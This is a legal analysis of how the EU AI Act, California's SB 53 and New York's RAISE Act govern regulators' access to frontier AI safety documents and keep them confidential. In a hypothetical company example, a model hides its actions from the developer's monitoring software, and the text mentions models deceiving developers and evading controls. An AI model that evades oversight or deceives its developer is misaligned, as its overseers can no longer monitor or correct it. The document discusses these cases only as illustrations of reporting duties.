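# Confidentiality of frontier AI documents held by regulators under the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

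## What regulators hold on frontier models and why it is kept confidential

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. The companies that build them have information that outsiders cannot easily get, such as how a model did in tests of whether it can help someone make a weapon, how well the company guards it against theft, and what happened when staff used it before release. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, adopted between 2024 and 2026, require developers to give some of this information to a public authority. All three laws also require developers to publish some information, but the authority gets more than the public does, and each law restricts access to the unpublished material.

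### Who must file, with whom, and from when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest of these laws. It covers chatbots, deepfakes and much else, and Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models. Its duties fall on "providers", meaning companies that place a model on the EU market, including American developers that sell there. Every provider must document certain information and supply it to authorities or to businesses that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control. EU Reporter (2025) gives the threshold for that category as 10^25 floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic steps used in training, which is a rough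 proxy for capability. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers and receives their documents.

SB 53 is narrower than the EU AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions, including the state's first annual report on incidents, to follow a year later. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the European threshold. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500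 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more obligations. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

California's disaster agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), receives the filings through a secure portal. Its page on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, SB 53's formal name, lists two kinds of report: critical safety incidents, and periodic summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

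The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that the legislature then had to pass separately, in what is known as a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment has two bill numbers because the Assembly substituted the Senate's S8828 for its own A9449, and S8828 became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to the legislative history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

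The amendment replaced the December text with a new article, so commentary from 2025 is a poor guide to what New York now requires. The main changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, were a revenue test identical to California's, which replaced the old definition of a large developer, and a cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers, to receive the documents. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared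 with 15 days in California. The Act binds no one until 1 January 2027, so in October 2026 the New York office has no incident reports or risk summaries that the Act required developers to send.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the category of most capable models | 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
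| Who owes the most | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives the documents | AI Office | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Start of the developers' duties | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before then | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### When the European rules on secrecy began

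Under the EU AI Act, the duty to keep documents confidential and the power to demand them started a year apart. The confidentiality duty, in Article 78, has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113, *Entry into force and application*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but point (b) lists Article 78 among the exceptions that apply from 2 August 2025. The law firm Noerr gives the same date for Article 78 in *2 August 2025 another milestone towards the full applicability*. A banner on a much-used unofficial copy of *Article 78* wrongly gives 2 August 2026, probably because Article 78 belongs to Chapter IX, which point (b) does not list as a whole.

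The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. It rewrote points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and added a point (d), but did not change point (b), which sets the date from which Article 78 applies. It also amended no article between 77 and 95, so the wording of Article 78 remains as first adopted.

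Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model for its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission sets out these powers in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and adds that the AI Office had already spent the previous year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

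For a year, the AI Office built up files without the power to compel anyone to add to them, and Article 78 protected those files from the start. Its plain wording covers information that authorities obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", whether or not they used a formal power to get it. A safety report that a company handed over in late 2025 to show good faith would have the same protection as one the Commission demands today. The files may be incomplete, since providers have until August 2027 to bring their older models into compliance.

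### What the secrecy protects

The most familiar reason for keeping such files confidential is to protect trade secrets. A safety report may explain which data and training methods gave a model a new ability, and a rival who read it could skip months of experiments. Article 78 of the EU AI Act expressly protects source code on this ground.

The developer's cybersecurity raises a more urgent problem. A useful filing about how an intruder reached a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts, which a thief would need to run the model) explains which defence failed. That explanation would help another intruder until the company repairs the defence, and it might help against other companies with a similar setup for longer.

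Public safety is another reason for confidentiality. A developer that tests whether its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon will have a record of the prompts that got past the model's refusals and the answers that specialists judged correct. A regulator needs that detail to assess the quality of the test, but someone who wants to misuse the model could use it as instructions. California's legislators cited this kind of danger when they made reports under SB 53 confidential. The state constitution requires them to justify any limit on public access to official writings, and they wrote in the bill that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

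National security overlaps with public safety, but the concern is what a foreign government might learn. If a developer and an intelligence agency jointly test whether a model can find flaws in power grid software, the results may reveal which flaws the agency knows about and which remain unfixed.

Finally, an authority may need to keep its evidence confidential until it finishes an investigation. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider understated a test result. If the Office's working papers became public during the investigation, the provider would learn what evidence the Office had and lacked, and employees could adjust their accounts to fit. Article 78 protects inspections, investigations and audits for this reason, and lists criminal and administrative proceedings separately.

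The three laws name slightly different interests. California and New York both list trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Neither list includes investigations, though California's remark about the response to an incident describes a similar interest. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lists investigations and classified information but not public safety or the developer's cybersecurity. Those presumably fall under "public and national security interests" and confidential business information, and the words "in particular" before the list allow for interests it omits.

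It also matters whose interest confidentiality protects. A developer can give up its own trade secrets, and some publish their methods freely, but a developer's consent doesn't make it safe to publish a test of a model's weapons capabilities. Companies also have a commercial reason to claim that embarrassing results are trade secrets, so those claims deserve closer scrutiny than claims that information about a pathogen is dangerous to release.

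Recital 167, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives another reason for confidentiality, the need for "trustful and constructive cooperation" among national and EU authorities. An authority in one country will hesitate to share a sensitive file if it expects a colleague elsewhere to leak it. The recital does not make the common and plausible argument that developers will write less candid reports if they fear publication. That argument is weaker where the law already compels developers to report and penalises false statements.

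### A duty to keep quiet and an exemption from disclosure

A document held by a regulator can be "confidential" under two different legal arrangements. A confidentiality duty forbids whoever holds the document to reveal it. A records exemption excludes the document from the public's statutory right to obtain official documents, which exists in California, New York and the EU. The agency may then refuse a request for the document, but the exemption does not, by itself, stop the agency from releasing it.

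SB 53 exempts reports of serious incidents from the California Public Records Act, the state's law on access to records, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist's request to read one. The exemption would not prevent the head of the agency from later choosing to release the report, though another law, such as the law on trade secrets, might. In the EU, the same decision would conflict with Article 78 of the AI Act, which imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act.

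The EU relies mainly on the duty of confidentiality in Article 78, which restrains officials whether or not anyone has requested a file. It also has a law on public access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, which has its own exceptions. California and New York rely on exemptions from their public records laws, and also limit which agency staff may read reports about a developer's internal use of its models. These limits bring the states closer to the EU's position than the exemptions alone would. Neither statute flatly forbids officials to disclose the reports, but an agency that must keep a report from most of its own employees could hardly publish it.

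When an agency refuses to release a document and cites an exemption, it has shown that it is allowed to withhold the document, and it is fair to ask why it chose to, whereas an agency under a confidentiality duty may have had no choice. In either case, the developer can normally publish its own report whenever it likes.

Confidentiality prevents outside scientists from comparing a developer's public claims with the test results behind them, or from knowing whether the regulator studied the file. This matters more when the law sets few requirements for the documents themselves. According to an analysis of SB 53 for a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A weak test can satisfy such a rule, and the specialists most likely to notice the weakness cannot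 see the details. Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but neither lets private citizens sue over them, so enforcement depends on officials noticing the discrepancy. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given outsiders more information. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. The public therefore has the least information about risks that arise inside the company, which it also cannot judge from its own experience.

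## Which documents are filed, published or kept by the developer

Under the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers send some documents to a regulator and publish some on their websites, but they keep many in their own files unless someone with the power to demand them does so.

| Where the document goes | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
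| To the regulator, without a request | Serious-incident reports; from signatories of the Code of Practice, also the unredacted safety framework and the Model Report | Critical safety incident reports; internal-use summaries | Critical safety incident reports; internal-use summaries; disclosure statement on identity, ownership and contacts |
| To the regulator, on request | Technical documentation; records of evaluations and risk assessments; other information needed to assess compliance; access to the model, including source code | No express power to request documents | No express power to request documents, but the New York office may add reporting requirements |
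| To companies that build on the model | Information on its capabilities and limitations | Nothing | Nothing |
| To the public | Under Article 53, a summary of the training content | Frontier AI framework; transparency report | Frontier AI framework; transparency report |
| Stays with the developer | Whatever the Commission has not requested and the Code does not cover | Full evaluation reports; the unredacted text of published documents, for five years | Full evaluation reports; the unredacted text of published documents, for five years |

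Most of the difference between Europe and the two states is in the row on requests. The European Commission can request documents that a developer never intended to send, while the state agencies must rely on what developers send them.

### Technical documentation and the Model Documentation Form

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluation. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents. The provider must keep this documentation up to date but does not have to file it. The provider prepares it so that the AI Office and the national authorities can obtain it "upon request", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

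Article 53 also requires developers to prepare a second set of information for "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the downstream information. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models.

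Many providers meet these duties through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which contains voluntary commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and identifies Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

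The transparency chapter comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each item has three boxes, for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and a cross marks each reader the item is meant for. The three are often meant to receive different versions of the same fact.

Suppose a model has 73 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train. The AI Office's version of the form includes both numbers to two significant figures. A national authority's version includes only a range for the parameters, 50 to 100 billion, and the order of magnitude for the computation, 10^25. A downstream company gets the parameter range and nothing about the computation. The form also gives the AI Office more precise figures for the size of the training data and the length of the training run than it gives national authorities.

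Both kinds of authority can learn how the developer obtained its training data, why it made its main design choices and how much energy it used, but downstream companies do not receive this information. Only downstream companies receive the hardware and software requirements, which they need to run the model.

A cross in an authority's box does not mean that the authority has the information. Signatories should give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, but the AI Office has to ask for its own. A national authority cannot ask the developer directly under the form's terms and has to go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task at that moment. The form's example is a national authority that is checking a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, whose maker built it on another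 company's model. (The hiring tool is an illustration; the form mentions only high-risk systems in general.)

The form is also fairly brief, with a recommended 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main design choices. It has no item for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an official could learn from a completed form how large a model is and roughly what data went into it, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

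### Safety documents for models with systemic risk

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Only the incident duty requires providers to send the authorities anything unprompted. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, but Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

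A provider could therefore comply with Article 55 by running excellent tests and keeping the results private until the Commission asked for them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter largely removes this option for signatories, who promise to send the AI Office two documents.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages risk across its models. A signatory has to explain which levels of risk it considers acceptable and why, what protections it would need at each level, and who in the company is responsible. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. That forecast would be valuable to a rival because it amounts to a partial product roadmap. California and New York do not require such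 a forecast in the frameworks that developers publish there.

Under the Code, a signatory that has notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk must confirm its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework. The same five-day deadline applies to updates, which must include a log of what changed and why.

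Signatories must also check at least every 12 months after release whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it, and must record any failures to follow it. The five-day rule in the European Commission's text covers the framework and its updates but does not mention these checks. An honest record of the failures might be more useful to a regulator than the framework itself, but the AI Office may have to request it.

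The other document is the Model Report, which covers a single model. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a guide to the Code from a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, signatories must submit the report to the AI Office before they place the model on the market, and it must detail the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and mitigated its systemic risks. This gives the AI Office a chance to read about a model before the public can use it, though a report submitted the day before launch would leave little time to act.

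Signing the Code doesn't settle whether a company has obeyed the law. Articles 53 and 55 let providers "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the Code's opening, following it isn't conclusive evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seems too generous in describing the benefit of signing as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies. Article 53 reserves that presumption for formal European standards. The AI Office therefore has reason to investigate beyond a Model Report even when the company has submitted everything the Code requires.

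A company that stays outside the Code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55. It has no fixed date for submitting a Model Report, but according to Christoph, the Commission warns non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail. The AI Office could end up with much the same documents from Meta as from OpenAI, but it would have to know which ones to request from Meta.

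### What the Commission can request or find out for itself

Article 91 is the Commission's main way to get documents that a developer has not volunteered. The Commission may request anything the provider wrote under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That phrase is broad enough to cover emails about a disputed test result or an outside tester's full report, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains responsible for it.

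The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, can also prompt a request. It must give substantiated reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, where it can find out what documents exist.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the scientific panel. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access through an API (the interface that software uses to query a model) or other technical means, including source code.

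An evaluation under Article 92 creates documents that the developer never had. If the AI Office's experts find a way past a model's safeguards, their report goes into the regulator's file, whether or not the developer's staff had already found the same weakness.

How much these files contain depends on how the AI Office uses its powers. Before those powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the Office could send requests to every signatory as a routine check, which would expose gaps early, or wait for a specific failure. He also described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and a small unit has a practical reason to request only what it has time to read.

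### What California and New York receive

The two states rely much more on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, and any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Officials read these documents on the company's website, as the public does. Only two kinds of safety report go directly to the state.

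The first is the report of a critical safety incident. These incidents range from mass-casualty events to some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the reporting mechanism to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. All of this could fit on one page. A developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but neither state requires this.

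The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to delay the report by prolonging its internal investigation.

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES or the New York office, so the agency that administers the law may learn of these risks after other authorities do.

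All frontier developers must report incidents, but the civil penalties in both acts apply only to large ones. A smaller developer that failed to report would break the law without facing those penalties.

Either state could also adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. In California, a developer that did so might send its incident reports only to the federal government, because the federal rule does not have to require a copy for the state. The New York State Senate's text, by contrast, requires developers that follow the federal rule to send the New York office a copy at the same time.

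The second kind of report is the internal-use summary, in which a large frontier developer summarises "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Developers submit one every three months by default. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, while New York's office must agree to the change.

Neither statute specifies how long these summaries must be or what they must contain. Thirty pages with test results might count as a summary, and so might two paragraphs concluding that the risk is low. The prohibition on materially false or misleading statements gives some protection against dishonest summaries, but less against accurate summaries that are uninformative.

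New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement resembles a company registration, listing the developer's business names and addresses, three contacts, and its significant owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or ownership of the model is transferred. Failing to file it, or to correct false information in it, can cost $1,000 a day.

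The California and New York agencies will routinely hold short incident statements and summaries of internal assessments, and New York will also hold company details. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to send the evaluation reports behind those statements and summaries.

### The fuller access in two earlier bills

Earlier bills in both states would have let officials read more. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to publish a redacted safety and security protocol, a document much like today's frontier AI framework, and to show the Attorney General the unredacted version on request. Under the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, developers would also have published a redacted protocol, and the state's Attorney General and homeland security division could have requested a version with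 only the redactions that federal law required.

The chapter amendment replaced that text. Under the new version, as under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither act gives officials the right to see that information. An official who suspected that a company had redacted a merely embarrassing passage as a trade secret would have to rely on investigative powers in other laws.

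The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act authorises the office to consider further reporting requirements. Its examples include information gathered after a critical safety incident and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Developers will already have published the redacted framework on their websites, so sending it to the office would add little unless the office received the unredacted version. SB 53 does not give Cal OES a comparable power to add new filings.

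METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, among other sources. This suggests that an American company that has signed the Code can write one framework for both. If it does, the EU's AI Office receives the unredacted text. SB 53 requires the company to publish the framework, but California officials may see only the redacted version.

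### Where one developer's six documents would go

Suppose Tarnwick, an invented San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in Europe and the United States in spring 2027. Tarnwick is a large frontier developer in California and New York and a provider of a model with systemic risk in the EU, and it has signed the Code of Practice. It has six documents about the model.

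A **system card** is the document that developers customarily publish with a new model to describe its tests and limits. In California and New York, it can serve as the transparency report if it contains everything the law requires, so Tarnwick publishes it on or before the release date and files nothing. Article 53 of the EU AI Act does not require a system card, but the AI Office can read the published one and compare it with the Model Report.

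Tarnwick's 120-page **biology evaluation report** describes two months of tests of whether the model helps people make a biological weapon. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the transparency report to include a summary of the assessment and its results, which might take up half a page of the system card. Tarnwick keeps the full report. In the EU, the Model Report must detail how Tarnwick assessed the risk, so the AI Office should learn the main findings before the release. The AI Office can also request the full report under Article 91, because Article 55 obliges Tarnwick to document its adversarial testing.

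**The outside tester's report.** Tarnwick also hired an independent laboratory, which found a weakness that the company's own scientists had missed. Both states require Tarnwick to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not require it to publish or file the laboratory's report, although a system card that left out the weakness might be misleading enough to break the law. In the EU, the Commission can request the report from Tarnwick under Article 91 if the report is needed to assess compliance. The AI Office would first have to know that the report exists, which it could learn from the Model Report, the system card or a structured dialogue.

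**The security plan** explains how Tarnwick guards the model's weights, including which employees can access which servers. California and New York require the published framework to describe how Tarnwick secures unreleased weights, but Tarnwick may redact details that would help a thief. It must keep the redacted passages for five years, though that rule covers only the published framework, not the underlying plan. The framework that Tarnwick sends to the AI Office must include an unredacted, high-level description of its security measures. The full plan stays within the company unless the Commission requests it.

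**The incident log.** Tarnwick's staff record everything from minor outages to serious failures. On Monday 1 March 2027, they discover that the model hid its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary internal work, and they immediately conclude that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tarnwick must send a short report to the New York office by Thursday 4 March and to Cal OES by 16 March. If the event also counts as a "serious incident" under the AI Act's separate definition, Tarnwick must inform the AI Office without undue delay. None of the laws requires Tarnwick to file the log itself, but the Commission could request it. The EU Code's preamble explains that a company should keep a log because information that leads up to an incident is often scattered around the company, and staff may have lost or overwritten it by the time anyone realises it matters.

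**The internal-use assessment.** Tarnwick's engineers used the model to write code for several months before its release, and a team assessed whether it could evade the company's controls. This is the only document for which the states have a clearer routine than the EU. Tarnwick must summarise the assessment for Cal OES and the New York office every three months, or on another schedule permitted by each state's rules. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission can ask Tarnwick for the assessment once the model is on the market. The Commission's position is weaker for the months before that, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they place them on the market. Tarnwick could argue that its engineers' work fell within that exclusion, and the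 AI Office could reply that writing production code every day is neither research nor prototyping.

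## Who may see documents held by the EU AI Office and national authorities

Once Tarnwick's Model Report reaches the AI Office, Article 78 of the EU AI Act limits who else may read it. The article places a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organisations that certify some high-risk products) and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the Act. That last phrase covers a consultant who tests a model for the AI Office, and probably the company that stores the Office's files. It doesn't cover a journalist who receives a leaked copy, because the journalist has no part in applying the Act.

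Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply Article 78 to the documents that model providers supply. Article 78 already covers whatever authorities obtain in their work, but parts of it mention only "AI systems", so the two provisions prevent an argument that models fall outside it. CMS's *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists information about a model's purpose, training and testing, including trade secrets, as protected by Article 78. The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 53(7) or Article 55(3).

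The Commission evidently does not think Article 78 makes its own requests secret. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon what the AI Office had asked the largest AI companies. She said the companies had replied but did not release their replies, and added that the Office had just sent two of them more questions.

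| Reader | What they may see | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | Whatever developers file or supply on request | Requests must cover only strictly necessary data |
| Other Commission services | Article 78 neither grants nor bars access | For AI systems, use only for the purposes of the AI Act |
| Scientific panel | Information the Commission requests for the panel's work | Substantiated reasons; necessary and proportionate |
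| Experts who evaluate a model under Article 92 | The model and whatever else the evaluation needs | Independence check, promise of secrecy, adequate security |
| National market surveillance authorities | Model information relevant to a high-risk product | Reasoned request to the AI Office under Article 75 |
| National bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents that a market surveillance authority holds | Necessary for their mandate |
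| Outside lawyers and experts for a company facing a fine | Most of the Commission's file, normally unredacted | After preliminary findings; they may not tell their client |
| Foreign regulators | Confidential information, where necessary | A confidentiality arrangement with adequate protection |

### What authorities may request and when they must delete it

Article 78(2) allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

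The security requirement sets no technical standard, and Article 78 does not require officials to hold a security clearance to open a file on a model's biological capabilities. The EU AI Act is much stricter about certain AI systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities provide themselves. The technical documentation for those systems must stay on the authority's premises, and only market surveillance staff with the right clearance may read it. Detailed results from a weapons-related test of a frontier model might do more damage if leaked, but they get comparable protection only if a government has classified them or the Commission chooses to provide it.

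The deletion rule could make it hard to check the AI Office's work later. Suppose Tarnwick submits a Model Report on 1 April 2027 that understates a test result. The AI Office reads it, sees no problem and takes no action, but two years later the model turns out to be far more dangerous than the report suggested. A later reviewer would want to know whether officials had missed warning signs. If the Office had deleted the report, the Office's notes might survive, since the rule covers "the data collected", but the reviewer could not compare them with the report.

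The AI Act sets no period for deletion, so how long regulators may keep a document depends largely on how long the original purpose lasts. The Commission has a good argument for keeping files for years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lets the Commission fine a provider within five years of the conduct, which is until April 2032 for Tarnwick's report. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, here April 2037, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

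The Commission may also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It would have trouble proving that the information was misleading if it had deleted the documents.

These arguments are strongest once the Office suspects something. If officials read a report and were satisfied, the developer could say that the purpose for holding it had ended and ask them to delete it. Outsiders know least about these decisions because they lead to no case or fine. Article 78 does not require the Office to log deletions, but the Office could reduce the problem by recording what it deleted, when and why. The log would not need to contain trade secrets.

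### Readers inside the Commission and on the scientific panel

Article 3 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and references to the Office count as references to the Commission. Article 78 therefore creates no information barrier between the officials who supervise AI models and those who, for example, enforce competition law.

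The Omnibus added a limit on reuse, but only for AI systems (products such as chatbots), not for the models inside them. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office may use the information it collects while supervising systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to recital 32 of the Omnibus, officials also need the company's agreement to use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or vice versa. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding in the way articles are.

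Tarnwick could rely on Article 75a for a reply about its chatbot, but its Model Report concerns the model, and Article 78 has no equivalent sentence. General principles of EU law on professional secrecy might still prevent a competition official from using the report as evidence, but arguing from those principles would be less secure than citing a clear rule.

Members of the scientific panel cannot browse the files themselves and depend on the Commission to request documents for them. CMS notes that member states may also call on panel members to help with enforcement, so the same scientist might read files for both the AI Office and a national authority. Article 78 applies to their work for either body.

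### National authorities

A national authority usually needs information about a frontier model because it is investigating a product that another company built on the model, like the hiring tool in the earlier example. If it cannot finish the investigation because it has failed to get that information, Article 75(3) lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office then has 30 days to supply the parts of its file that it considers relevant, which the authority must keep confidential under Article 78.

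The Omnibus did not change that route, but it reduced what national authorities supervise themselves. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, with exceptions that include regulated products and some systems of financial institutions and law enforcement. If French officials suspect that Tarnwick's own chatbot breaks the Act, they must now ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office has four months to tell them whether it will act. If it does, it must keep them informed of major developments "without disclosing any confidential information", so the officials may learn the outcome without seeing the evidence.

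Some information about these systems reaches national authorities without a request:

- When a provider reports a serious incident with a high-risk system, the Office must promptly send the relevant information to the authority where the provider or its representative is based.
- It must send the same authority a copy of any request for information it makes to the company. The rule doesn't mention the company's reply.
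- If outside experts or auditors help the Office monitor such systems, it must share what they find with the relevant national authorities.

None of these rules covers a Model Report as such.

The Omnibus also rewrote part of Article 77, which covers access to information by national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. These bodies may ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documentation "created or maintained" under the Act that they need for their mandate, and the authority must obtain it from the company where necessary. An equality body that suspected the hiring tool of discrimination might therefore read information about the underlying model that had gone from the AI Office to the market surveillance authority. Article 78 applies to the equality body too.

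Article 78(3) covers onward disclosure of information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Anyone who wants to disclose it may have to consult the authority it came from and the "deployer", the body that uses the AI system. The paragraph also refers to high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use, and to disclosures that would jeopardise security. It is unclear whether these conditions limit the whole duty or only the part about deployers. Either way, the duty is only to consult, so the originating authority can object to a disclosure but cannot veto it. CMS wrongly says that paragraph 3 requires consulting the provider. Paragraph 3 would give Tarnwick no right to hear about a disclosure beforehand.

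### Outside experts who evaluate models

Experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model may see more than anyone else outside the company. The Commission's procedural rules allow it to demand every level of access that the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity. This keeps the evaluation confidential from the company, which might otherwise learn what the testers were looking for.

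The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, or through its ordinary procurement procedure, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Before appointing anyone, it must consider several possible conflicts of interest:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with a provider;
- whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before;
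- whether the expert had a contract with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months.

Experts must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

The Commission must consider these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. It may need that flexibility because few organisations can do this kind of work. The laboratory that found the weakness in Tarnwick's model would be well placed to test it again, but it would be checking its own earlier findings and might hope for another contract from Tarnwick. A strict ban on experts with recent contracts would remove these problems, but could leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint.

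Experts must commit to protecting the sensitive information they receive, and the Commission must assess their security procedures before appointing them. They must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the general rule on professional secrecy for people who work for EU institutions, and with the limits on collecting and keeping data in Article 78 of the AI Act.

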